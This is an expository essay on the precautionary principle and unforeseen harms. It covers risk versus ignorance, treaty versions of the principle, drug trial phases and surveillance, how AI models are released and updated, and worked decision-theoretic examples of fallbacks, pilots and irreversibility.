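# Precaution against unforeseeable harms: drug safety practice and its limits for AI systems

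## Unforeseen harm, precaution and the stages of drug safety

Nobody foresees some of the harms of a new product when it goes on sale. Regulators, lawyers and philosophers of risk disagree about whether this ignorance is a reason to hold back (something bad may be waiting), a reason to go ahead (nobody has raised a definite objection), or no reason either way (the unknown may as easily turn out well as badly). The question is an old one in medicine. Governments tightened the control of new drugs after a poisonous sulfanilamide elixir in 1937 and again after thalidomide in 1962, which *Ethics of Clinical Science in a Public Health Emergency* interprets as precaution. The question is newer in artificial intelligence, where developers release systems whose behaviour they have tested but not explicitly programmed.

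### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Decision theorists sort situations by what the person deciding knows. Under *risk*, she knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as a roulette player does. Under *uncertainty*, she knows the possible outcomes but cannot assign them meaningful probabilities. Andreoletti, Chiffi and Taebi (2022), in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on severe uncertainty, quote the economist John Maynard Keynes's example of the price of copper in twenty years. It will be higher, lower or the same, but nobody has a scientific basis for saying how likely each is. Under *ignorance*, she does not know all the possible outcomes. A householder who insulated his boiler with asbestos before anyone had linked it to lung disease could weigh the cost and the danger of fire, but he would not have known to consider lung disease, the most important outcome.

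These definitions follow the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. Usage varies, and Andreoletti and his co-authors use "ignorance" only for a total absence of knowledge. Here it means that the decision-maker knows some of the outcomes but not others, as it does in *Back to WHAT?*, on research ethics in the Covid-19 pandemic.

The philosopher Dominic Roser doubts that the distinction between risk and uncertainty matters in practice. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics* summarises his argument that policymakers almost always have some subjective probability, however poor, and should use it if it is the best they have. Even if sound, the argument does not cover ignorance. A person can roughly estimate the probability that copper doubles in price, but not the probability of an outcome that has never occurred to her. At most she can reserve some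 probability for "something else", and she cannot work out from that figure how bad the outcome would be or what to do about it.

Ignorance also calls for different measures than uncertainty does. In *The precautionary principle*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Bourguignon (2015) pairs uncertainty with measures that reduce exposure to particular hazards, and ignorance with measures that reduce the impact of surprises. For example, a regulator who suspects that a food dye causes cancer can restrict the dye. Without a specific suspicion, the regulator can still limit a product to a few people at first and allow wider use only after seeing the results (*staged exposure*), and can prepare a way to stop or reverse the release (a *fallback option*).

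An *unforeseen* harm is one that the people who approved or released a product had not listed as a possibility. An *unforeseeable* harm, a much stronger claim, is one that they could not have listed with the knowledge and tests of the time. A company that skips an available animal test and then poisons its customers can truthfully say that it did not foresee the poisoning, but not that the poisoning was unforeseeable. Ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who could have remedied it with modest effort, and philosophers treat it that way. Phil Robichaud, in the same issue on climate ethics, asks whether ignorance about climate change can itself be blameworthy.

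The distinction between unforeseen and unforeseeable harms matters for policy as well as for blame. If a harm was foreseeable but missed, the remedy is better checking before release, through more tests, a wider range of test subjects or a second reader for the results. But no test known at the time would have found an unforeseeable harm, so the money is better spent on staged exposure, monitoring the product in use and ways to stop its use.

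Many notorious harms belong to neither group, because somebody foresaw them. Bourguignon draws on two European Environment Agency reports, which collected cases such as leaded petrol, the pesticide DDT and passive smoking, where governments responded decades late despite early warnings. Such cases make up much of the argument for precaution. Although they are good evidence that officials wait too long after a warning, they offer little guidance on what to do when there has been none.

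### Three versions of the precautionary principle

The *precautionary principle* is a family of rules that permit or require protective action before science has established a harm. It began as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or foresight principle, in German air pollution law of the 1970s and spread through environmental treaties. *The Idea of Precaution* notes that the French and Italian literature uses a separate term, *prevention*, for measures against a danger whose probability is already known.

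Munthe (2020) reports in *Precautionary Principle* that the philosopher Daniel Steel splits every version of the principle into a harm condition (how bad the threat must be), a knowledge condition (how much evidence there must be for it) and a recommended precaution. The versions below differ most in the precaution they recommend.

The *weak* version holds that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. Its standard text is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), under which states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. A government can still postpone a measure for other reasons, such as excessive cost, without breaking the principle.

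The *burden-shifting* version comes from a meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, officials and activists at Wingspread, a conference centre in the United States. Their statement, in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It adds that the proponent of an activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof", but does not specify how much the proponent must prove or whether the activity must stop in the meantime.

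On the *strong* version, nobody may release a product without proof that it is safe. The United Nations' *World Charter for Nature* (1982) comes close to this. Under the Charter, an activity likely to pose a significant risk to nature should not proceed where its potential adverse effects "are not fully understood". Munthe proposes a milder version, in which society has reason to prevent an activity unless someone has shown that it does not impose *too serious* risks. The qualifier "too" matters because the literal demand for proof of safety is open to the objection that no new technology could ever meet it.

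The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) reprints the wording of most of the relevant treaties, including two ministerial declarations on the North Sea, the Paris convention on the north-east Atlantic, the Protocol on Biosafety for modified organisms, and the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health. The table sorts them by version of the principle. Two of the texts require governments to act but do not shift the burden of proof, so they fall between the weak version and the burden-shifting one.

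| Text | What it provides when evidence is incomplete | Version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World Charter for Nature, 1982 | Risky activities should not proceed while their effects are not fully understood | Strong |
| North Sea declaration, 1987 | Action may be necessary before clear proof of a causal link | Weak |
| North Sea declaration, 1990 | Governments will act on persistent toxic substances without proof of a causal link | Between weak and burden-shifting |
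| Rio Declaration, 1992 | Lack of full certainty is no reason for postponing measures | Weak |
| Conventions on biological diversity and climate change, 1992 | Close to the Rio wording; the climate text adds that parties should take precautionary measures | Weak |
| Paris convention, 1992 | Governments must take preventive measures on reasonable grounds for concern | Between weak and burden-shifting |
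| WTO agreement, Article 5.7 | A state may act provisionally, and must then seek more evidence and review the measure | Weak |
| Wingspread statement, 1998 (not a legal text) | Proponents bear the burden of proof | Burden-shifting |
| Protocol on Biosafety, 2000 | Lack of certainty does not stop a state from deciding on imports of modified organisms | Weak |
| European Commission communication, 2000 | Lack of proof does not justify inaction; the producer may have to supply the evidence, case by case | Weak, with burden-shifting as an option |

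The treaty that founded the European Union names the precautionary principle but does not define it, so the courts have determined what it requires. Bourguignon reports that in 2004 the European Court of Justice applied a strong version of the principle to protected nature sites, ruling that authorities may approve a project only once they are convinced that it will not harm the integrity of the site.

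Nearly all of these texts start from a threat that somebody has already identified. The European Commission states explicitly that recourse to the principle "presupposes" that someone has identified potentially dangerous effects and that a scientific evaluation has failed to determine how large the risk is. This is uncertainty in the sense defined above. Read literally, the Commission's principle does not cover a harm that nobody has thought of. The European Environment Agency's 2013 working definition does mention ignorance, but it also asks for "an appropriate strength of scientific evidence", and it is hard to see what that evidence could be about if nobody has thought of the harm.

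Drug law is the important exception. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the European Union's official summary, consumers in Europe must in most cases show that a product is dangerous, but this rule does not apply to medicines, pesticides and food additives. The law treats these substances as hazardous until the company has done the scientific work to show otherwise, and the Commission counts this requirement for prior approval as one way of applying the principle. Every new drug must be tested whether or not anyone suspects a particular harm, so drug regulation addresses ignorance of possible harms in a way that the environmental treaties mostly do not.

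Even drug law does not follow the strong version literally. Regulators approve medicines with known and sometimes serious side effects when the benefits outweigh them. The Commission also notes an exception that allows unproven substances to be used for testing. Without it, companies could not produce the evidence the law requires.

### The life of a drug

Under *approval regulation*, a regulator requires tests and may veto a product based on the results. For drugs, this takes the form of staged exposure, in which each stage includes more people than the one before. Larger stages can reveal less frequent harms, but more people suffer if the drug proves unexpectedly harmful. The figures below come from *Step 3*, a public guide by the United States drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

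**Laboratory and animal tests.** Researchers test the drug for toxicity in cells and animals before any person takes it. These tests can detect a poison that acts on biology animals and people share, but they will miss a harm that depends on something unique to humans. Before human trials begin, the company sends the FDA its animal data, manufacturing details and trial plans. The FDA has 30 days to review them and can order a "clinical hold" that delays or stops the trial.

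In **Phase I**, between 20 and 100 people, usually healthy volunteers, take the drug over several months while researchers adjust the dose to learn how much the body tolerates. The unexpected harms this phase can reveal are common reactions that appear quickly, including any not seen in animals.

In **Phase II**, up to several hundred patients with the disease take the drug for several months to two years. Many will be older than the volunteers or taking other medicines. This stage can reveal fairly common side effects and those that appear only in sick people, but it includes too few patients to establish whether the drug works.

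Phase III trials involve 300 to 3,000 patients, last one to four years and supply most of the safety data. Their size and duration make it easier to detect harms that are rare or slow to appear. If the drug raises the rate of an already common illness, a doctor can't tell from a single case whether the drug caused it, but comparing treated patients with a control group may reveal the increase.

According to the FDA, about 70% of drugs move on from Phase I, 33% from Phase II and 25 to 30% from Phase III. At those rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter Phase I make it through all three phases. Many of the rest fail because they do not work, so the overall failure rate does not measure how often trials catch unforeseen harms.

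**The approval decision.** Physicians, statisticians, pharmacologists and chemists at the regulator review the company's data. Nobody new takes the drug at this stage, so the review can only catch an unforeseen harm that is already in the data or a test the company should have done but didn't. The regulator can still refuse the drug before it reaches the public, a power it largely loses after approval.

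**Phase IV studies.** After approval, people whom the trials left out take the drug, and some patients take it for far longer than trial participants did. *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* lists the harms that trials before marketing tend to miss: rare effects, effects that arise after years of treatment, and effects in groups such as pregnant women, children and ethnic minorities. Phase IV studies follow several thousand patients and can detect some of these harms. They work best when researchers already have a question to investigate, and they can also miss a harm that affects one patient in many thousands.

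**Spontaneous reports** of suspected reactions come from doctors, pharmacists and patients. The World Health Organization has led this kind of monitoring since 1970 and, with a centre in Uppsala, Sweden, maintains a global database of the reports, according to *Pharmacovigilance of herbal medicines*. Of all the stages, this one depends least on anyone having guessed the harm in advance, because a doctor who sees something strange can report it without a theory. It is also the noisiest, because reports do not show how many people took the drug without harm, and a doctor who sees an ordinary heart attack in an old patient may never suspect the drug. A pattern in the reports is therefore only a *signal*. As *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* stresses, a signal is by definition an uncertain finding, and regulators base their recommendations on the analysis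 that follows. Phase IV studies, spontaneous reports and similar work together make up *post-market surveillance*.

**Label changes, withdrawal and recall.** These steps limit further harm after surveillance has detected a problem, but they cannot undo doses that patients have already taken. A label change adds a warning or narrows the group of patients who should take the drug. A withdrawal ends the drug's sale. A *recall* removes or corrects packages that the company has already distributed, sometimes only the faulty batches.

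### Learning systems

A *learning system* is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. The developer sets up a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and feeds it examples. A training program measures how far each output is from the wanted one, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a great many times. The trained *model* may read X-rays or answer questions in fluent prose, but nobody has written down the rules it follows, and inspecting the weights seldom reveals them. Developers therefore learn what a model does largely by testing it. They run it on examples held back from training and on standard sets of problems (*benchmarks*), and they ask testers to provoke bad behaviour on purpose (*red-teaming*). These tests cover a small sample of the inputs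 that users will later supply, and the testers mostly choose that sample with some particular failure in mind.

A developer can release a model by keeping it on its own servers and letting people use it over the internet, starting with a small group if it wishes. It can also publish the weights (*open weights*), which lets anyone copy, run and alter the model. The model's behaviour can change after release, because the developer may train it further on new examples (*fine-tuning*), rewrite its standing instructions or connect it to new tools. A change on the server can reach every user within hours. Drug trial results still apply to a tablet in a pharmacy because it contains the same compound as the tablets in the trial, but after a model is updated, the earlier test results describe a version that is no longer in use. A developer that hosts the model can put the old version back for everyone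 at once, an option no drug company has. It can't do this with open weights, because the copies are on other people's machines.

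## Does not knowing what could go wrong favour restraint?

Suppose a regulator lists every harm anyone can think of for a new product and finds that the benefits still outweigh them. She also knows that such lists have missed things before. Grant and Quiggin (2012) argue in *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* that this can be a reason to refuse the product. Their argument assumes that the list is incomplete and that most of what is missing from it is bad. If both are true, counting only the listed harms makes poorly understood products look better than they are, and a rule against such products can correct the error.

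Showing that a list is probably incomplete is fairly easy, but the argument for restraint depends on the missing items being mostly bad, which is much harder to show.

### How to know that a list is incomplete

Economists call ignorance of some possible outcomes *unawareness*. A decision-maker may still suspect that she has overlooked something, but she can't say what, because once she names a possibility she is no longer overlooking it. In the companion paper *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness*, Grant and Quiggin show that, under the standard logical definitions of belief and awareness, nobody can believe that there are propositions they are unaware of.

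Grant and Quiggin get around this by using induction from experience. In their model of a game against nature, the full game is a tree with a branch for everything that nature and the player can do, but the player sees only some of the branches. She may discover new branches as she plays, and each discovery shows her that her earlier tree was incomplete. Grant and Quiggin count a statement as supported by induction if the player believes that it was true at some time in the past and does not believe that it was ever false. After she discovers one new branch, the statement "there are possibilities I am unaware of" meets this standard.

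A single surprise is enough to meet the test, and no number of years without one can overturn the result, because a year without surprises does not show that the list was complete. But the conclusion gives the player a reason to prefer one option to another only if it does not apply equally to all of them. She must therefore also be able to judge, from experience, that she understands some options well enough for her list to be complete in practice. A highway department that has laid the same asphalt for forty years can make this judgement about the asphalt, but not about a new polymer.

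The player still doesn't know what is missing, so she can't include it in a calculation. Grant and Quiggin instead recommend a *heuristic*, here a rule that removes some options before she compares the rest. Based on what she can see, the rule can only hurt her, since it may remove the option that looks best. Someone who could see the whole tree, or the player herself looking back later, might judge that the rule made her better off.

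### A numerical illustration

In a hypothetical example, a familiar option has a value of 10. A new option has a value of 14 in every case an analyst has listed, but there is a 10% chance of an outcome that is not on the list. An analyst who counts only the listed cases compares 14 with 10 and picks the new option. If the unlisted outcome is an average loss of 60, the new option's expected value is 0.9 × 14 − 0.1 × 60, or 6.6, so the familiar option was the better choice.

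Suppose that a fallback option caps the loss at 10. The new option is then worth 12.6 − 1, or 11.6, so it is again better than the familiar one. But if having the fallback lowers the new option's value by more than 1.6 in every case, the familiar option is better.

So far we have assumed that every surprise is a loss. If the unlisted outcome is as likely to be a gain of 60 as a loss of 60, the two cancel and the new option is worth 12.6, which makes it the better choice even without a fallback. A fallback that caps the losses but not the gains raises its value to 15.1, more than it would be worth with no surprises.

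| The unlisted outcome (10% chance) | Calculation | Value of the new option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left out of the analysis | 14 | 14 |
| A loss of 60 | 12.6 − 6 | 6.6 |
| A loss capped at 10 | 12.6 − 1 | 11.6 |
| A gain or a loss of 60, equally likely | 12.6 + 3 − 3 | 12.6 |
| A gain of 60 or a loss capped at 10, equally likely | 12.6 + 3 − 0.5 | 15.1 |

The decision would not change if surprises were only slightly more likely to be harmful than beneficial. If every surprise is a gain or a loss of 60, about 72% of them have to be losses before the familiar option is better. The premise that most surprises are bad is therefore too weak in this case, because they have to be bad enough, on average, to cancel the new option's advantage on paper.

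### Avoiding surprises or limiting them

Grant and Quiggin develop their rules through an environmental example. A decision-maker can approve a project or keep the status quo, which yields nothing. She knows that the project may do minor damage, but it has not occurred to her that it may do major damage. Before deciding, she can pay for a study that reveals which kind of damage the project risks, but not whether that damage will occur.

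Grant and Quiggin use symbols throughout, so the numbers here are invented to fit their assumptions. The project brings a benefit of 10, and the study costs 1. There is an 80% chance that the hazard is minor and would do damage of 8, and a 20% chance that it is major and would do damage of 200. In both cases the damage occurs one time in four. A project with the minor hazard is therefore worth 10 − 2, or 8, and one with the major hazard is worth 10 − 50, or −40.

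A decision-maker who considers only the hazards she knows about expects a value of 8 from approving the project. She thinks the study would waste money, because no result she can imagine would change her mind. She approves the project without it, and the true expected value of that choice is 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 40, or −1.6. Because she is unaware of what she has missed, she also sees no reason to look for it.

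The *strong form* of Grant and Quiggin's principle applies where there is a "secure" option, meaning one not open to surprises. Under it, she must "exclude any strategy that is subject to unfavorable surprises", so she rejects the project and gets 0. She must also refuse the study, because it might uncover a hazard that made her reject the project, and she would then have the cost of the study and nothing to offset it. Grant and Quiggin find it perverse that a rule meant to encourage care should rule out an investigation.

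Their *modified form* allows a strategy that is open to bad surprises if the decision-maker can add a fallback option that limits the damage. Here she commissions the study and keeps the right to reject the project afterwards. A surprise can then cost her at most the price of the study, which she knows in advance.

| Rule | What she does | True expected value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count only the known hazards | Approves without a study | −1.6 |
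| Strong form | Rejects without a study | 0 |
| Modified form | Studies, then approves only if the hazard is minor | 5.4 |

Grant and Quiggin prove that the modified form does better than the strong form whenever a bad surprise is less likely than not. A plan counts as having a fallback only if what it gains without a surprise, *g*, is greater than the most it can lose with one, *l*. If the probability of a bad surprise is *p*, the plan is worth at least (1 − *p*)*g* − *pl*. When *p* is below one half, this is more than half of *g* − *l*, which is positive. The limit of one half is cautious. In the example, *g* is 7 and *l* is 1, so the plan beats the status quo whenever *p* is below seven in eight.

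The study in this model is unusually powerful because it uncovers a hazard that nobody suspected. Real studies mostly test for hazards that somebody thought of, so a fallback against unforeseeable harm has to work even after the project has begun.

### The burden of proof

Grant and Quiggin adapt their example to the situation in most regulation, where one party proposes a project and another approves it. The company receives the benefit and would pay for the study, while the public suffers any damage. If the regulator approves whatever has no known serious hazard, the company will not commission a study, since a study costs money and could only turn an approval into a rejection. A company that privately suspects a problem has even less reason to look for it.

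The incentive changes if the regulator rejects unstudied projects, because a study is then the only route to approval. A company that understands this will pay for a study even if it sees no danger. If the company too suspects there may be surprises, it applies the modified form to its own spending and commissions the study as long as the benefit is more than twice the study's cost. This is how Grant and Quiggin interpret the Wingspread statement's requirement that proponents bear the burden of proof.

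This reading is milder than a demand for proof of safety, because the company can win approval by showing that it has looked for bad surprises or that the loss from any that remain would be small. It also justifies the burden of proof even when nobody has suspected a particular harm, which the environmental treaties do not do. But the model assumes that the regulator can learn the truth from the study. A company that designs its own study can choose one unlikely to find anything, so a real regulator has to specify the tests as well as demand them.

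### Every option carries unknown harms

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argues that the precautionary principle, in its strong versions, "leads in no direction at all", because regulation and inaction both create risks. If a regulator approves a drug, it may poison people, and if she refuses it, people may die of the disease it would have treated. A rule against creating risks would therefore forbid both approving the drug and refusing it.

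Sunstein attributes the principle's popularity to habits of thought that lead people to overlook some risks. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so they notice what a new technology may take away and overlook what they lose by going without it. They wrongly believe that nature is benign. They also neglect the wider effects of regulation, such as the dangers of whatever replaces a banned product. Because people overlook these risks, the principle appears to give clear advice.

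Grant and Quiggin answer that their principle applies only where there is a secure option, and they concede that without one it might forbid everything. An option is secure if all its possible harms are foreseen and have probabilities. If doctors know how often an untreated disease kills, refusing the drug is secure in this sense, even if many patients die.

This makes the principle consistent, but not necessarily wise. The strong form would refuse a drug that saves most patients from a fatal disease, because the drug might have unexpected effects while the course of the disease is known. To avoid this, the regulator must weigh the known harms of refusing against the possible surprises of approving, which is much of what Sunstein asks for. She must also check that the status quo is familiar. Early in an epidemic of a new virus, doctors may know less about the course of the disease than about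 the side effects of a vaccine made by an established method, so doing nothing would be the less familiar option.

In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, the philosopher Rupert Read answers the charge of paralysis differently, arguing that precaution has to consider all the dangers of a course of action. Someone who never leaves the house for fear of traffic is not being cautious, because a life without exercise is also dangerous. Read also makes a much stronger claim than Grant and Quiggin, that a threat is more urgent when nobody can calculate it, because the harm may be worse than anyone supposes. He concludes that people who distrust climate models should be keener to cut emissions.

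Yet Read accepts that the unreliability of a model "cuts both ways", so that things may also turn out much better than expected. He still favours restraint because he has in mind situations where the possible gain is fairly small and the possible loss is open-ended. In such situations, greater uncertainty does make the worst outcomes more important. But someone must first show that the losses are open-ended and the gains are not, which can't be done by appealing to ignorance.

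### Do good and bad surprises cancel out?

Grant and Quiggin do not show that surprises are mostly bad. They introduce the idea with an "if", and later assume that past experience will normally support it in the problems where people invoke the principle. Roy and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Grappling with Ignorance*, treat good and bad surprises more evenly. Their examples of large events that the decision-maker had not contemplated include falling in love unexpectedly as well as betrayal by a business partner. When they measure how much ignorance matters in a decision, they give gains and losses of the same size equal weight.

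Memory is a poor guide to the balance of good and bad surprises. In Roy and Zeckhauser's example, a man comes home to find a note on the kitchen table. His friends will repeat the story for years if his wife has left him for good, but nobody will repeat it if she has gone to the supermarket. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that supporters of precaution treat past regulatory failures as a kind of "inductive evidence" for reform, but a list of failures likewise cannot show how often a new technology surprised people pleasantly or not at all. Roy and Zeckhauser's own cases illustrate how people behave but don't show how often different outcomes occur. The cases come mostly from novels and plays, because announcing a laboratory experiment on unimagined outcomes would give the surprise away.

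There are nevertheless some general reasons to expect more unforeseen harms than unforeseen benefits. A company develops a product because it has already identified a benefit, and it has more commercial reason to look for further benefits than for harms. By the time of release, it is likely to have found most of the benefits, so the effects it has missed will probably include more harms than benefits. The imbalance is smaller where a regulator forces the company to search for harms too, and some unforeseen effects are beneficial. For example, Pfizer first tested sildenafil for angina and found that it treated impotence.

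Another reason for restraint applies to products that interfere with an evolved or finely adjusted system, such as the human body. Most arbitrary changes to a working system make it work less well. This argument assumes only that a healthy body already works, not that nature is benign, a belief Sunstein criticises. It is weaker when the system is already failing, as in a dying patient.

Scale of use and *tight coupling*, where trouble in one part of a system quickly spreads to the others, mainly affect the size of surprises. An unexpected harm in a product that a million people use on the same day reaches all of them before anyone can respond, whereas an unexpected benefit often reaches nobody until someone notices it and works out how to use it. Novelty makes it more likely that something is missing from the list, but does not indicate whether the missing thing is good or bad, so novelty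 alone cannot justify restraint.

A better test would start from approvals instead of scandals. A researcher could take every product of one class approved in a given decade, list the effects regulators knew about at the time, and record every effect discovered in the next twenty years, good or bad, with its size and the number of people affected. Roy and Zeckhauser recommend work of this general kind, which studies surprises as members of categories instead of as isolated events. The researcher would still need to correct for missed benefits, because monitoring systems are designed to detect harm, and a new benefit usually stays hidden until somebody runs a trial. The researcher would also have to weigh the effects by size as well as count them, since one disaster can outweigh a hundred small benefits. For a technology without a history, the researcher would have to use the record of the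 most similar technologies, and people could disagree about which those are.

Without such evidence, we still can't assume that the unknown goods and bads balance. That claim needs support just as much as the claim that surprises lean towards harm. Treating the two sides alike may be reasonable if there is no information either way. But philosophers who write about *cluelessness*, the inability to say whether an action will do more good than harm in the long run, point out that there are often many considerations on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Assuming a balance is then as arbitrary as favouring one side. Past discoveries have often overturned a verdict, but that doesn't show which way the next one will point. Someone who has changed her mind three times about a chemical has reason to expect a fourth change, but not to expect that it will be for the worse.

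### Where does the 10% come from?

The 10% in the illustration has no source, and it is hard to see how it could have one. Grant and Quiggin admit that induction from past surprises does not yield well-defined probabilities. Roy and Zeckhauser explain in their handbook chapter *Ignorance* that records help little because these events tend to be unique and most of the possible ones never happen. When an event happens a second time, people can predict it, so it no longer counts as a surprise. Someone who takes precautions also cannot find out whether those precautions prevented anything.

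Philosophers have not settled how to fill the gap. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, notes that epistemologists have a well-developed account of how a person should adjust her degrees of belief when she gets new evidence, but no satisfactory account of how she should adjust them when she thinks of a new possibility. Some philosophers conclude that the orthodox Bayesian theory, on which rational people hold numerical degrees of belief and revise them by the rules of probability, must be wrong. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024) argues that this conclusion does not follow. Even if that defence succeeds, the rules of probability keep a regulator's beliefs consistent with one another but don't determine how much probability she should reserve for "something else".

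However, as Roy and Zeckhauser point out, leaving the unknown out of the calculation in effect sets its probability at zero, which is the least defensible figure for an unfamiliar product. Estimates can be too low because people overrate how much of the future they have anticipated, or too high because they vividly remember past shocks.

The decision may not need a precise figure for the chance of a surprise. In the illustration, with a loss of 60, the familiar option is better if that chance is above about 5.4%. If a fallback caps the loss at 10, the threshold rises to about 16.7%. A regulator who believes the chance is between 6% and 15% would therefore refuse the product if there is no fallback and accept it if there is one.

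Decision rules that use no probabilities are of limited help. *Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a decision-maker can apply it only if she can rank the possible outcomes, and she cannot rank one that she has not thought of. A cap on the loss solves this problem by making the worst case a known −10. But maximin then rules out the new option however unlikely the surprise is, because −10 is worse than the familiar option's 10. *Minimax regret*, the rule of minimising the largest possible gap between what she gets and what she could have got, also rules it out, because the largest regret is 20 with the new option and only 4 with the familiar one. Both rules therefore exclude an option that would be a good bet on a rough estimate of the probabilities.

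A more practical response is to choose arrangements that work across a wide range of probabilities. *Reasoned Decision Making Without Math* (Smithson and Ben-Haim, 2015) recommends adaptable strategies where no realistic mathematical model is possible and protection against surprise therefore cannot be calculated. A known upper limit on the loss also helps. *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk* uses the example of crossing a road, where precaution does not require anyone to stay on the pavement because the worst outcome, though terrible for one person, is not a catastrophe for society.

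Roy and Zeckhauser also consider when the unknown deserves attention. They suggest a quick, intuitive check of each decision for warning signs: high stakes, an unfamiliar situation, a complex setting that makes outcomes hard to predict, or strong emotions. Only decisions that fail the check get slow, careful thought, which may uncover something that wishful thinking had hidden. If a serious threat of surprise remains, they advise changing the choice, usually to something more flexible. For example, a professor with an attractive offer from another university can go as a visitor before resigning her old post.

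They test this procedure on invented numbers. An ordinary outcome is worth 1,000 and a bad surprise is worth 0. A more flexible choice lowers the value of the ordinary outcome to 960 but raises that of the surprise to 400. The quick check flags 10% of decisions, and careful thought confirms a serious threat in half of those. In that 5% of decisions, the flexible choice leaves a 20% chance of a surprise, whereas their totals imply 40% if the person changes nothing. Ignoring the problem gives an average of 979, while the procedure gives 991.2 after small deductions for the time spent thinking.

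Nearly all of the improvement comes from that one decision in twenty. A person who made the flexible choice every time could not average more than 960, even if it prevented every surprise, so indiscriminate caution is worse in this example than no caution. The figures also assume that surprises are bad on average, as Grant and Quiggin's argument does. Roy and Zeckhauser warn that in practice people who recognise their ignorance tend to stay with what they have, partly because they fear blame for acting more than blame for doing nothing. A regulator who says that too little is known to approve a product may be showing this bias rather than judging the product.

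### When ignorance should count

Ignorance strengthens the case for restraint when a new product is more likely than the alternative to have unforeseen effects, and when there is evidence that such effects in its class are harmful enough, on average, to outweigh its visible advantage. Both conditions are easier to meet for a tenth painkiller than for the first treatment of a fatal disease. The nine older painkillers are familiar, and the tenth may offer little that they don't, so even a modest average harm from unforeseen effects can justify refusing it. The untreated disease is familiar too, but it is so bad that the treatment's unforeseen effects would have to be terrible to justify refusing it.

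If somebody can limit the damage without giving up too much, the same ignorance supports releasing with a fallback rather than refusing. Ignorance favours neither choice when the alternative is just as open to surprises, or when no evidence suggests that surprises will be mostly good or mostly bad. The regulator should then decide on the drawbacks and benefits she can list. Ignorance can even favour going ahead if she can stop the bad surprises early and keep the good ones. This changes when a harm is irreversible, because no fallback can undo it.

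## Irreversible harm and the cost of waiting

Irreversibility gives a reason for restraint even to someone who expects good and bad surprises to balance. She can still release a product next year if she holds it back now, but she can't undo permanent damage after releasing it. Holding back keeps her choice open, which is valuable if she may later learn how to choose better. But it also delays the product's benefits, and in medicine patients sometimes die because a treatment that could have saved them was held back.

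### The value of an open choice

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered a wilderness area that a government could develop but never restore. Even if development looks slightly more valuable on average, the government may do better to wait when nobody yet knows how much future generations will value the wilderness. If preservation turns out to be worth little, the government can develop the land then, and if it turns out to be worth a great deal, the wilderness will still be there. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

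Arrow and Fisher called this extra value of waiting *quasi-option value*. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and the decision-maker could learn something by waiting. Even a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk, and cares only about the average result, can gain by waiting.

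### A pilot before release

Suppose a new product has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case it is worth 100, and a 10% chance of doing permanent harm, in which case it is worth −1,000. The expected value of full release is then 90 − 100, or −10, so a regulator who had to decide today should refuse it.

A small pilot changes the answer if it reveals whether the product is safe. If the product is safe, the delay reduces its benefits by 10. If it is harmful, the participants suffer a harm of 20, and the regulator then cancels the release.

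| Plan | If all is well (90%) | If the product is harmful (10%) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release at once | 100 | −1,000 | −10 |
| Pilot that reveals the truth, then release only if safe | 90 | −20 | 79 |
| Pilot too short to reveal the harm, then release | 90 | −1,000 | −19 |
| Release at once, with a way to stop the harm at 50 | 100 | −50 | 85 |

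The short pilot loses as much to delay as the informative one but reveals nothing about the harm, so it is worse than releasing at once. A moratorium without research has the same defect. A pilot with a probability *q* of revealing the harm is worth 98*q* − 19. This is better than refusal when *q* is above about one in five, so even a rather unreliable pilot can be worth running.

Immediate release is worth more than the informative pilot if somebody can limit the loss to 50, or to any amount below 110. Waiting is therefore better only if it provides new information and nobody can undo the harm.

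A pilot can even reveal a harm that nobody has thought of, as long as the people running it record whatever happens to the participants and not only the outcomes they expected. Harms that take years to appear are harder to detect. A six-month pilot can't reveal a cancer that takes ten years to develop, and people would miss out on far more of the benefits during a ten-year pilot.

### When better science is on its way

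Officials who suspect a pollutant is harmful often expect research to settle the matter within a few years, but they have to decide whether to cut its use before then. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, ask whether a society that expects to learn more about a substance that may be toxic should use less of it at the start than a society that doesn't. The two societies hold the same beliefs about the substance, and both use it in two periods. Any damage comes in the second period and depends on how much has accumulated.

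Expecting to learn more about a substance has two opposing effects on how much of it a society uses now. The society can adjust its later use to the facts, so it expects to be better off and has less reason to make sacrifices today. But its later use will also depend on what it learns, which makes its future less predictable. A careful society saves when its future is unpredictable, which here means using less of the substance now.

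The balance depends on the society's attitude to risk. *Risk aversion* measures how much it dislikes a gamble, and *prudence* measures how strongly it saves when its future becomes riskier. If *v* is the value it places on consumption, absolute risk aversion is *A* = −*v*″/*v*′ and absolute prudence is *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″. Gollier and his co-authors prove that the prospect of better knowledge justifies using less now only if *P* is larger than 2*A*. Economists commonly use a formula for *v* in which *A* is γ/*c* and *P* is (γ + 1)/*c* at consumption *c*, where the constant γ sets the attitude to risk. The condition then holds only if γ is below 1. Estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so the condition may not hold.

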